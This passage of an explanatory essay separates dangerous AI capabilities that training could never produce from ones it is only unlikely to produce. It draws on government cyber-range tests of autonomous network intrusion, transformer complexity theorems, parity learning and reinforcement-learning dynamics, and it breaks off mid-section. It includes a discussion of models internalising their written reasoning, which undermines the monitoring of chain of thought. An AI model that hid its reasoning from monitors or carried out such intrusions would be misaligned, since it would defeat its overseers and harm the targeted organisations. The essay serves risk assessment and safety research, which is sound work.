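# Which dangerous AI capabilities training could never produce, and which it is only unlikely to produce

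## What it means to say that a training run could not produce a capability

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an inexperienced person make a biological weapon. Developers and government institutes test new systems for such capabilities, and many of their decisions rest on a judgement that a system cannot do a particular thing, or that further training will not enable it to. Someone who makes such a judgement may mean that no way of training the system could produce the capability, or only that the training a developer actually carries out is unlikely to produce it. People use "could not" for both claims, but evidence that supports the second, weaker claim is often far from sufficient for the first.

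### Capabilities, and how developers make a model

A test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, shows why the word "capability" needs care. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the test, "The Last Ones", as a simulated company network of four subnets and about 20 machines. The model must complete 32 steps without human help, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the steps.

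A success rate of 3 in 10 is enough for an attacker who can make ten attempts and does not mind setting off alarms, but not for one who gets a single attempt before the defenders react. A capability is therefore best understood as a kind of task that a system succeeds at reliably enough to matter, under stated conditions of prompting, tools and number of attempts. OpenAI includes some such conditions in its thresholds. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems "without human intervention".

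*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites another definition, a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model can then have a capability that no test has ever brought out. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) instead equates a capability with a stable pattern of performance across groups of test items that share the same conditions. This definition makes it much harder to say that a model has a capability its tests haven't shown, because the capability is just the pattern in the test results.

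A language model is a large network of simple calculations. The architecture determines how the calculations connect, and adjustable numbers called weights determine what they output. The weights start random. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The result is the base model.

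Post-training then changes the base model in two main ways. With demonstrations, the developer supplies examples of the wanted behaviour, and training makes those examples more likely. With rewards, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that it is too coarse to treat demonstrations as imitation and rewards as discovery. Demonstrations can come from a stronger model and contain behaviour that the learner rarely or never produced. Many reward methods penalise departure from the base model, and so mainly shift probability among answers the base model could already give.

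A training process is the whole recipe of architecture, data, objectives and budget. A training run is one execution of that recipe, from one set of random starting weights to one finished model. A model's selection history is everything that earlier data, rewards and choices among checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) have kept or discarded up to a given moment. Two copies of a model can share a name but have different selection histories. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the older checkpoint. AISI does not report what Anthropic changed between the two.

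A route is a sequence of training steps that leads from a starting model to one that has the capability. Routes include sequences that no developer would ever choose. Someone who picked exactly the right documents in the right order might produce a model that no ordinary training process would.

### Two logical forms

Write X for the capability and C for the fixed conditions, that is, for whatever a claim of impossibility holds constant: architecture, data, budget, method, tools. Write T for a particular training process that stays within C. The two claims are then:

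- *Unreachable in principle:* for every sequence of training steps that C allows, the model at the end of it lacks X. No route exists.
- *Improbable along the path:* a route exists, but the probability that T yields a model with X, starting from where the model now stands, is at most some small number p.

If capability X is unreachable for training process T, then T will not produce X, because it has no route to it. But T's failure to produce X doesn't show that X is unreachable. A process may have a one-in-a-million chance of producing X, while a slightly different process produces it every time.

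The two claims also differ in what would disprove them. A claim that X is unreachable within C covers every way of training a model within C, so a single model with X, trained within C by anyone and for any reason, disproves it, but that model is compatible with a claim that X is improbable. If each run has a 1% chance of producing X, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent runs produces it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so one success among the hundred would be unsurprising. A success on the first run would be a reason to doubt the 1% figure, and successes on the first two runs would be a much stronger reason, but neither would contradict it.

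Here p is the probability that a training run produces the capability. The 3 in 10 figure for Claude Mythos Preview instead describes attempts by one finished model. A model can succeed at every attempt even if the process that made it had little chance of producing such a model. Attempts are also far cheaper to repeat than training runs. Nobody trains a frontier model a hundred times to see how often a capability appears, so estimates of p at that scale have to come from indirect evidence.

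### Five claims that "it could not" may express

The table lists five things people mean in practice by "could not", from the strongest denial to a claim in which the speaker concedes the capability altogether.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| No weights compute X: no setting of the architecture's weights gives a network that does the task. | One setting of the weights that does it, even if somebody constructed it by hand. |
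| Such weights exist, but no feasible training finds them. | One training run, within the stated data, budget and methods, that ends in a model with X. |
| This training process is unlikely to find them. | Repeated runs that yield X much more often than the stated probability. A single success only weakens the claim. |
| This training run did not find them. | Success by the finished model, as reliable as the definition of X demands and under the conditions it states. |
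| This model has X, but the tests did not show it. | Failure that persists through every reasonable effort with prompts, tools, budget and light further training. In practice this is never quite conclusive. |

Claude Mythos Preview finished the 32-step intrusion, which refutes the two strongest claims that training could not produce this capability, at least for its own architecture and for training of the kind Anthropic can afford. The result is much weaker evidence of how likely such training was to produce it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the intrusion, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is some evidence that the outcome was not a fluke of one training run.

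A second AISI test from the same months shows how a result about one checkpoint can be mistaken for a limit on training. In April, AISI wrote that Claude Mythos Preview "could not complete" Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). In May, the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The April statement remains true because it concerned one checkpoint under one budget, but it would have been wrong as a claim about what training could make of that model. AISI had also warned that the failure was little evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range.

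The last two rows are the hardest to tell apart because a failed test fits both. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for offensive cyber skills, reports that average success on its multi-step attack scenarios rose from 27% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. In a separate suite of tasks on real software and hardware, neither model solved any challenge in the "Elite" class. This may be because neither training run produced the necessary capability, or because the tests failed to elicit it. Even a detailed record of a failure may not show which ability the model lacked. On The Last Ones, the openly downloadable model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

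### What a "cannot" holds fixed

Every claim in the table depends on which conditions are held fixed. The same is true in biology. For example, Weber says in *Modeling the Biologically Possible* that the laws of physics rule out a flying elephant, but a feathered one is impossible only "relative to our actual evolutionary history". For AI, some conditions belong to training and determine which routes exist. Others belong to the test and are part of the definition of X, so changing them changes what counts as having the capability. The 32-step intrusion is a good case for varying these conditions one at a time.

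A language model can read only a limited stretch of text at once, called its context window. A long intrusion produces more commands and output than will fit, so a network with a fixed window cannot have the whole record in view. Simple software can largely overcome this limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes context compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier turns once the running record passes 130,000 tokens, and then continues the work. An architecture with a much larger window would also relax the limit. So even if a network cannot keep track of a long intrusion by itself, the system that an attacker would use may be able to.

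**Data.** Suppose a developer removed every document about computer security from the training text and then post-trained the model on demonstrations of polite office work. Li and Liu point out that demonstrations with no positive example of a behaviour give training no signal for finding it. This training would probably not produce a model that can break into computers, but it could, since general skill in programming and system administration might provide much of what an intrusion requires. If the developer also rewarded the model for every machine it took over, the model's own attempts would serve as data, and training could reinforce any that succeeded even partly.

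Developers set a budget for training, and testers set another for each attempt, which has turned out to matter a great deal. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. Of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues compared there, three were still making progress at that cap, but Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5 levelled off well short of the end, apparently because it had reached the limit of its skill. On shorter tasks, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not do those tasks. The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds 3 times in 10, a tester who makes one attempt will report failure 70% of the time, and one who makes three will see only failures about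 a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

Without a command line and a network connection, no model can complete even the first step of an intrusion, because it can only write text. Philosophers would say that such a model lacks the opportunity rather than the ability, so a safety claim based on missing tools holds only until someone supplies them. Once a model has a command line, a lack of other tools is no longer a firm limit, because the model can write its own. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models built or repaired tools as they needed them in a later and harder AISI test.

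A claim made without stating any of these conditions is hard to assess, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample by saying it broke an unstated condition. McFadyen and colleagues state the conditions on their own results. Where extra tokens brought little gain, they attribute this to their test protocol and leave open the possibility that other tools or other ways of using the tokens would do better.

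### Two errors

The distinction matters in practice because people make two opposite errors. One is to treat the improbable as impossible. The harder test just mentioned, Zero Energy, is a simulated network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI was right to run the test despite its forecast. It would have been a mistake to treat the forecast as a guarantee and put off preparations until 2027. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations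 to regard any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

Almost nothing is strictly impossible for a language model, but that does not make every conceivable capability equally pressing. The last step of the model's calculation gives every token a probability above zero, so even a network with random weights has some chance of typing out a complete and correct intrusion. If it chooses more or less evenly among 100,000 tokens, the chance of any particular sequence of 1,000 tokens is about 1 in 10^5000. Many different sequences would work, but far too few to make success likely. Li and Liu conclude that a nonzero probability is too weak a test, and instead ask what a model can produce within finite budgets of sampling, search and training, which they call its accessible support.

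Cautious official wording can lead to the same error. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote of its coming Astra model that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". That phrase alone would be true of many models that nobody has any particular reason to worry about. It deserved attention because OpenAI tied it to strong results in preliminary evaluations.

The Zero Energy result is also easy to overstate. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models skip the outer machines they should have had to break into first. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also warned that it was "perhaps likely" that one of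 these models, working unaided, could already break into some British companies with the level of protection his agency usually finds. He advised organisations to start by exposing fewer systems to the internet.

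## What a network cannot compute and what gradient training does not find

Two of the strongest meanings of "it could not" are that no setting of a network's weights performs the task, and that such weights exist but no feasible training finds them. Computer scientists have proved theorems of both kinds about the transformer, the architecture behind essentially all large language models. These theorems have precise conditions, so readers can check how much they rule out and what happens when one of the conditions changes.

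### How much sequential work one token gets

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to each vector a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so if every step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the model can do only about as many steps as it has layers. A longer input adds vectors to process in parallel but doesn't add layers.

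*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) made this precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates without loops. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least a set number of them are 1. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if it can be solved by circuits of threshold gates in which the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, and the depth (the longest chain of gates from input to output) stays constant as n grows.

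Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that the transformer's arithmetic uses a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length. This is just enough to refer to any position in the input. For a million tokens, it is about 20 bits, or a small multiple of 20. They proved that every problem such a transformer solves exactly, when it answers straight after reading the input, lies in TC⁰. The proof replaces each layer with a constant-depth circuit. The hardest part is averaging over n positions, which is possible because threshold gates can add n numbers in constant depth. The number of layers is fixed, so the full circuit also has constant depth.

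The TC⁰ limit depends on the precision assumed. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends it to arithmetic far finer than anyone uses in practice. Real models use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, and for them *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit. Without written steps, such a transformer stays within AC⁰, the class that remains when the circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot tell whether a sufficiently long string contains an odd number of ones. Li and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier work, involving the rounding that computers do after every addition. They left open whether the TC⁰ limit holds with this rounding when floating-point precision grows with log n.

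Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from parallelism. Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the hardware processes all positions at once, but any equally parallel architecture would probably have similar limits.

### Five balls and an unproved conjecture

Suppose five balls lie in a row and a text lists a series of swaps: balls 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, and so on. The task is to work out where ball 5 ends up. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses this example to illustrate what mathematicians call the word problem of S₅, the set of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. The paper shows that the same structure appears in tracking chess pieces from a list of start and end squares, the values of variables through a program, and who holds which coin in a story. Tracking which stolen password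 currently opens which machine looks like the same type of task.

Whether a light switch is on after n flips depends only on the number of flips, which threshold gates can count in constant depth. With five balls, the order of the swaps matters, and nobody has found a comparable shortcut. The natural parallel method is to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then pair the results, and so on. Each round halves the list, so n swaps take about log₂ n rounds. This puts the problem in the class NC¹, which contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. In the 1980s Barrington proved that tracking five balls is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so if constant-depth threshold circuits could do it, they could solve every problem in that class.

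If TC⁰ differs from NC¹, then no transformer of fixed depth can follow five balls through an arbitrarily long list of swaps in a single pass. Complexity theorists widely believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that it is still an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length. If someone proved that TC⁰ equals NC¹, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem would still hold, but it would no longer imply that no weights can perform the ball-tracking task.

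Merrill and Sabharwal caution that the limit concerns exact solutions and applies only once the input is long enough. How long that is depends on the model. Combining a million swaps in pairs takes 20 rounds. If each round needs only a layer or two, a model with several dozen layers may well have enough depth for any list that fits in its context window.

Merrill and colleagues also tested the prediction by training small models. Each model read a sequence of rearrangements from A₅ (the 60 members of S₅ that consist of an even number of swaps) and had to give the combined result after every item. Transformers and two state-space models, which carry a running summary through the text, needed more layers to reach 90% accuracy as the sequences got longer. A recurrent network, which updates its state one token at a time, needed only one layer at every length.

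This fits the theory, but the control experiment makes it harder to interpret. The transformers also needed more and more layers for another set of 60 operations, in which order matters but which constant-depth threshold circuits (TC⁰) can handle. Merrill and colleagues suggest that transformers may be unable to represent everything in TC⁰, or that a constant-depth solution may exist but be difficult for training to find. A trained network's failure therefore does not by itself show whether the network cannot represent a solution or training did not find one.

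The success of the recurrent network also shows that the limit is specific to an architecture. Recurrent networks went out of favour largely because each step has to wait for the one before, which makes training slow. *M²RNN* (2026) cites the five-object problem as a reason to bring a more powerful form of recurrence back into language models.

### Written steps, more layers and tools

A transformer can get around this limit without any change to its architecture by writing down intermediate results, which is called chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, and the model makes another full pass through its layers to produce that next token. For the five balls, it can write out the current order after each swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so the work per line is small and constant. According to *Reasoning with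 Latent Thoughts* (2025), one or two layers are then enough.

Li and colleagues proved more generally that a transformer of constant depth that writes T intermediate tokens can reproduce any circuit of T gates. In their construction, each token records the output of one gate. To produce the next token, attention retrieves the two values that the next gate needs, and the small network in the layer combines them. In their experiments on the five-object problem, models that answered directly scored around 20% in most cases, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. Shallow models that wrote out the intermediate orders solved the task.

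Li and colleagues tested whether the models with written steps did better only because their training examples contained more information. They trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back as input. These models had the extra information but no extra sequential computation, and they did worse than the models with written steps on the three tasks that theorists believe are inherently sequential.

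The number of steps matters. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what different budgets add for an input of length n:

- With a number of steps proportional to log n, the model gains little or nothing. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) has since shown that it remains within TC⁰.
- With a number proportional to n, it can imitate any finite-state machine, which includes following the five balls.
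- If the number may grow as any fixed power of n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that, for any reasonable budget of steps at least as long as the input, even a slight increase, such as from n to n^1.01, lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. The proof builds on the time hierarchy theorem, an established result about ordinary computers, so it does not depend on a conjecture like the one about TC⁰ and NC¹. Any such fixed budget therefore leaves some problems that transformers cannot solve, but the proof does not show whether any task of practical interest is among them.

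Extra layers help too, and few are needed. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that if depth grows in proportion to log n, transformers can decide whether a path connects two points in a directed graph, a problem that is probably outside TC⁰. If depth stayed fixed, width would probably have to grow faster than any power of n. Some designs get more depth by running the same layers repeatedly. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes one that can connect points up to 3^L links apart after L loops, so 13 loops cover about 1.6 million links.

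A model with access to a command line doesn't have to do the sequential work itself. It can write a short program that reads the list of swaps and tracks the balls, and the computer can run that program on a list of any length that fits on the disk. The TC⁰ theorem applies to a single pass of the network, not to a network combined with a computer that runs its programs, which is what an attacker would routinely use.

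### Limits that no architecture lifts

Some limits remain even with all of these remedies. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer with unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It can compute anything a computer can, but nothing more. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For similar reasons, no system can correctly determine, for every piece of software, whether it contains a given kind of flaw.

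This gives defenders very little protection, because an attacker needs only one flaw in one program and can fail on all the others. The same theorem applies to human security researchers, and they find exploitable flaws all the time.

Cryptography provides a more useful limit. Cryptographers assume that certain calculations, such as recovering a private key from the matching public key, take more than polynomial time on ordinary computers. If they are right, no amount of training will enable a transformer to do these calculations in a polynomial number of steps. That would rule out one dangerous capability, reading well-encrypted traffic by calculation alone. But this limit is also unproven, and it leaves open the ways attackers usually get around encryption, such as stealing the key or exploiting a mistake in the software that uses it.

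Missing information sets the firmest limit. If a computer generates a random 128-bit key and nothing about the key ever reaches the model, the chance that the model guesses it in one attempt is 1 in 2^128, or about 3 in 10^39. No training data, reward or architecture can improve on that. The condition is that the information is absent from every input, including the results of tools, and this is hard to guarantee for a system with a network connection, because administrators do leave keys in configuration files. Nor can a model know the result of a laboratory experiment that nobody has run, although it may predict the result from similar experiments or tell a user how to run it. (Developers can also try to create such gaps by removing documents from the training data, which raises problems of its own.)

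The limits on computation exclude few dangerous capabilities. No model can detect software flaws infallibly or guess well-made secrets, and probably none can break sound encryption by calculation. Taking over an ordinary company network requires none of these abilities, and models have already completed the simulated 32-step intrusion without them.

### Why parity gives the gradient almost no signal

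The limits on learning are of a different kind, and theorists usually illustrate them with a problem called parity. Each input is a string of n random bits, and somebody has secretly chosen k of the n positions. The answer is "odd" if those positions contain an odd number of ones, and "even" otherwise. The learner sees many strings with their answers and must learn to answer correctly for new strings.

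A transformer can easily represent the solution. One layer of attention can compute the fraction of ones among the k secret positions by giving them equal weight and the rest none, and a small network can then determine from that fraction whether the number of ones is odd or even. Li and colleagues note that constant depth is enough at logarithmic precision even when every position counts, and a single layer sufficed in their experiments. But ordinary training provides almost no indication of where suitable weights are.

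Suppose the secret positions are 4, 17 and 32, and the network currently computes the parity of positions 4, 17 and 33. The two rules disagree whenever bits 32 and 33 differ, which for random bits is half the time. A guess with two of the three positions right therefore scores 50%, the same as a guess with none right. Training works by small improvements, but here the score doesn't improve until all three positions are right.

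We can make the same point using the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the average error fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. The answers are +1 and −1, h is the secret rule, H is the set of candidate rules, and f is the network's output. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the gradient is E[(f − h)∇f], where E is the average over inputs and ∇f describes how the output changes with the weights. Only the term E[h∇f] depends on the secret rule.

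Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated and behave geometrically like perpendicular axes. A vector of limited length cannot point far along many perpendicular axes at once. Similarly, if F² is an upper bound on the mean squared size of ∇f, the squared sizes of E[h∇f], summed over all candidate rules h, total at most F². Averaged over the |H| candidates, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret therefore has a squared size of at most F²/|H|. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) takes this bound from earlier work by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues and builds its hardness result on it.

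With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. The useful part of the gradient is typically at most 1/140 of F, because 140² = 19,600. If training estimates the gradient from random examples, the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so it takes on the order of 19,600 examples to reduce the noise to the level of the signal, which is quite feasible. With k = 10, there are about 10.3 billion sets, the useful part falls to about 1/100,000 of F, and a single informative gradient takes on the order of 10 billion examples.

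The same sum gives a lower bound on the number of training steps. A statistical-query learner never uses individual examples and only receives averages over the data, each with some error. Training on large batches comes close to this. Suppose each answer is a gradient with an error of up to τF, where τ is a small tolerance. Because the squared sizes add up to at most F², at most 1/τ² candidate rules can shift the gradient by more than τF. For all the others, an answer that doesn't depend on the secret is still within the permitted error. Each query can therefore eliminate at most 1/τ² candidates, so the learner needs roughly τ²|H| queries to identify the rule.

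With a tolerance of 1%, a query eliminates at most 10,000 candidates. The bound is two queries for k = 3, which rules out nothing of interest, and more than a million for k = 10. It becomes prohibitive when k grows in proportion to n, because |H| then grows exponentially. Kim and Suzuki consider this case. When the errors in the gradients are exponentially small and there are enough examples, any method that makes a polynomial number of gradient queries has at most a tiny probability of doing appreciably better than guessing.

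The theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the errors in the gradient to hide the signal, which is not how ordinary sampling noise arises. It also assumes that the method works with averages. Each example gives one linear equation about which positions belong to the secret set, so a learner that can combine individual examples can solve for the set by Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for linear systems. For 50 bits, slightly more than 50 examples are usually enough, whatever k is. Kim and Suzuki add that, according to work by Abbe and Sandon, even a neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent can solve parity in polynomial time. No one has therefore proved that gradient training in general cannot learn parity.

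*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) summarises a second explanation of the difficulty, from Hahn and Rofin. They show that when transformers learn parity, the loss landscape is very steep around a solution, so small changes in the weights change the error sharply. Abbe and colleagues propose a more general measure, the globality degree, which is roughly the number of input tokens a learner must consider together to get any information about the answer. For parity with k secret positions, the globality degree is k. They argue that transformers can efficiently learn functions with a high globality degree only with a chain of thought, although the general form of this claim is still a conjecture.

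### Steps and curricula that make parity learnable

Parity becomes much easier to learn when training rewards partial results. Kim and Suzuki split the calculation into a tree. The model first computes the parity of pairs of secret bits, then the parity of pairs of those results, and so on up to the final answer. The loss counts errors at every point of the tree. They proved that a one-layer transformer can then learn any such parity rule in a single gradient step if it sees the correct earlier results while it predicts each new one, a technique called teacher forcing.

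This works because it leaves far fewer candidates to search. With n = 50 and k = 10, the tree has nine results, counting the final one, and each is the parity of two earlier values. There are at most 58 earlier values, and so at most 1,653 pairs to choose from. Training therefore involves nine separate searches of that size, each with its own signal, instead of one search among 10.3 billion sets.

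Kim and Suzuki also trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 examples of 64-bit inputs with 8, 16 or 32 secret positions. With 32 positions, a model trained only on final answers learned nothing. Its outputs settled near zero, halfway between the two possible answers, and a version with several layers did no better. A model that was given the intermediate labels, but had to build on its own earlier results during training, made progress on the early steps and then became unstable as errors accumulated. The model solved the task with teacher forcing. It also solved the task when a filter blocked the later steps until the earlier ones had become informative, and its error then fell in stages as it learned the tree one level at a time.

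The theorem alone does not imply that the direct model would fail with 100,000 examples. For a polynomial number of examples, the proved gap between learning with and without intermediate steps begins at around n^11 examples, or on the order of 10^20 for 64 bits, ignoring constant factors. The failure is still good evidence that this kind of training does not find parity in practice.

There is also the question of where the intermediate labels come from. Only somebody who already knows the secret positions can supply them, and this is true even of the version without teacher forcing, because the loss still compares each step with the correct one. The result shows that a teacher can pass on a rule that a learner would hardly ever discover from final answers. It does not show that a learner could discover the rule alone. (A reward for the final answer only leaves reinforcement learning with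 a similar shortage of signal.)

Training on easy inputs before hard ones can provide a signal without any labels for the steps. Suppose each bit is a one only 5% of the time, and k = 10. When a given secret bit is a zero, the answer is "odd" about 31% of the time, and when it is a one, about 69% of the time. An irrelevant bit makes no difference. A few thousand examples are enough to pick out the secret positions one by one, and training can then move on to inputs with equal numbers of zeros and ones. If training had started with those balanced inputs, each bit would have looked irrelevant on its own.

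*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) tests another curriculum. In the first phase only the first bit varies, in the second phase the first two, and so on for 20 phases. Each phase should be easy, since the model only has to learn whether the latest position belongs to the secret set. Yet a one-layer transformer that had to answer directly got steadily worse as the number of relevant bits rose. When the number of intermediate tokens grew with the difficulty, accuracy stayed close to perfect. An easy order of examples was therefore not enough for this small model, which also needed intermediate tokens to compute the answer.

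Two other papers show that training can later remove the written steps. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves this for a simplified one-layer transformer that first learns a hidden parity from supervised steps. Training then removes the steps a few at a time, starting from the left, until the model gives the answer in a single step. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reaches a similar result with the tree of pairs, where training gradually replaces the written results with blank tokens and the model learns to compute them in its hidden layers. In both cases, the finished model does what direct training could not teach it. Someone who examined only its inputs and outputs could not tell that it had learned from written steps.

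This matters to developers who monitor a model's written reasoning and hope that it must write down any long calculation. Parity is a counterexample. The hope may be justified for the five balls, because if TC⁰ differs from NC¹, no curriculum can teach a model to track an arbitrarily long series of swaps within a fixed number of layers. Even then, the model would have to write down its work only when the series is too long for its layers to handle, and nobody has worked out that length for a frontier model.

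Written steps do not make every representable task learnable either. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports that standard training on swaps of five objects can get stuck in poor solutions. A few tokens decide whether the answer is right, and they are easily lost among many routine ones. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* makes the same distinction for depth, noting that a proof that a looped model can represent an algorithm does not show how a model trained with a few loops will behave when run with many more.

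### Using such theorems as evidence about a real system

Merrill and Sabharwal include planning among the problems that log-precision transformers cannot solve exactly, assuming the usual conjectures. This does not rule out a transformer carrying out a network intrusion, even though an intrusion requires planning. Claude Mythos Preview has carried one out, and this contradicts none of the theorems. The model wrote down intermediate steps and used a command line, so it was not limited to a single pass. It also had to plan only one intrusion of moderate size, while the theorem concerns a method that solves planning problems of every size without error.

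The learning results concern a typical case more than a worst case, since they assume that the secret rule is drawn at random from a very large set. They also assume that the learner starts with no information about which rule it is. A language model starts post-training with more than that, because it has already trained on textbooks, programs and worked solutions, many of which spell out intermediate steps. Learning parity is also like opening a lock that gives no sign until all ten digits are right. Breaking into a network gives far more feedback, because every command returns some output and attackers can usually tell when they have compromised a machine.

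The parity theorem proves only that a stated method is unlikely to find a random rule within a stated number of steps, although researchers often describe the problem as impossible to learn. With the right intermediate labels, a network can learn the rule in one gradient step. A developer who wanted to rely on the theorem would have to show that neither the training data nor the rewards contained anything that could serve as such labels, which would be very hard for a model trained on a large part of the public internet.

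## How reinforcement learning finds rare behaviours and when it fails to

In the parity experiments, someone supplied the correct answer for every example. Reinforcement learning needs only a score, or reward, for each of the model's own attempts. Developers can therefore train a model on tasks they cannot solve themselves, as long as a program can recognise success. But a behaviour that the model never tries earns no reward. If no demonstration covers a dangerous capability, whether the model learns it depends largely on how rare the first successes are and whether training happens to sample one.

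### One update, and why a group of failures teaches nothing

Take a single task, such as retrieving a file from a protected machine, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes a group of attempts at the task. The algorithm computes the average reward r̄ and the standard deviation σ within the group, and gives attempt i the advantage

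A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ,

with a tiny constant added to σ to avoid division by zero. It then shifts the weights in the direction Σ A_i ∇log π(y_i). Here π(y_i) is the probability that the model gives to attempt y_i, and ∇log π(y_i) is the direction in which that probability grows fastest in relative terms. Attempts above the group average become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

GRPO gives successes more weight when they are rare within a group of attempts. If 1 of 8 attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If 4 of the 8 succeed, each success gets only +1. This makes GRPO well suited to amplifying rare behaviour, provided that the behaviour appears in the group at all.

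If all 8 attempts fail, every r_i is 0, so r̄, every advantage and the sum are also 0. An attempt that came within one command of success then contributes no more than one that typed nonsense. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls such sets of attempts zero-advantage groups and notes that they arise mostly on the problems a model would learn the most from.

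Groups with no successes are common even for behaviours that are not very rare. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no success (0.99^16 ≈ 0.85). If it succeeds once in a million attempts, about one group in 62,500 contains a success.

A model can still improve on a task after a zero-advantage group, because the other tasks in the batch change the weights that all the tasks share, and progress on easier ones can raise the chance of success on this one. Developers can also help directly by supplying worked solutions. Cai and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts the model needed for its first success, up to a limit of 256. In each round, they took ten problems that it solved only after somewhat more than 32 attempts and ten just beyond the 256-attempt limit, and trained the model briefly on a teacher's worked solutions before returning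 to GRPO. After three rounds, the share of test problems that the models solved at least once in 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. A claim that reinforcement learning will not find a capability may therefore stop being true if developers supply as few as twenty worked examples a round.

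### Accessible support and its four regimes

At the level of outputs, strict impossibility is almost an empty category, because the model gives every token a probability above zero. The function responsible, called softmax, turns the network's score z_v for each token v into a probability:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u).

A language model computes each token's probability from the exponential of a finite number, which is always positive, so every possible text also has a probability above zero. Some probabilities become exactly zero when the sampling software keeps only, say, the 50 most likely tokens, but whoever runs the model can change that setting.

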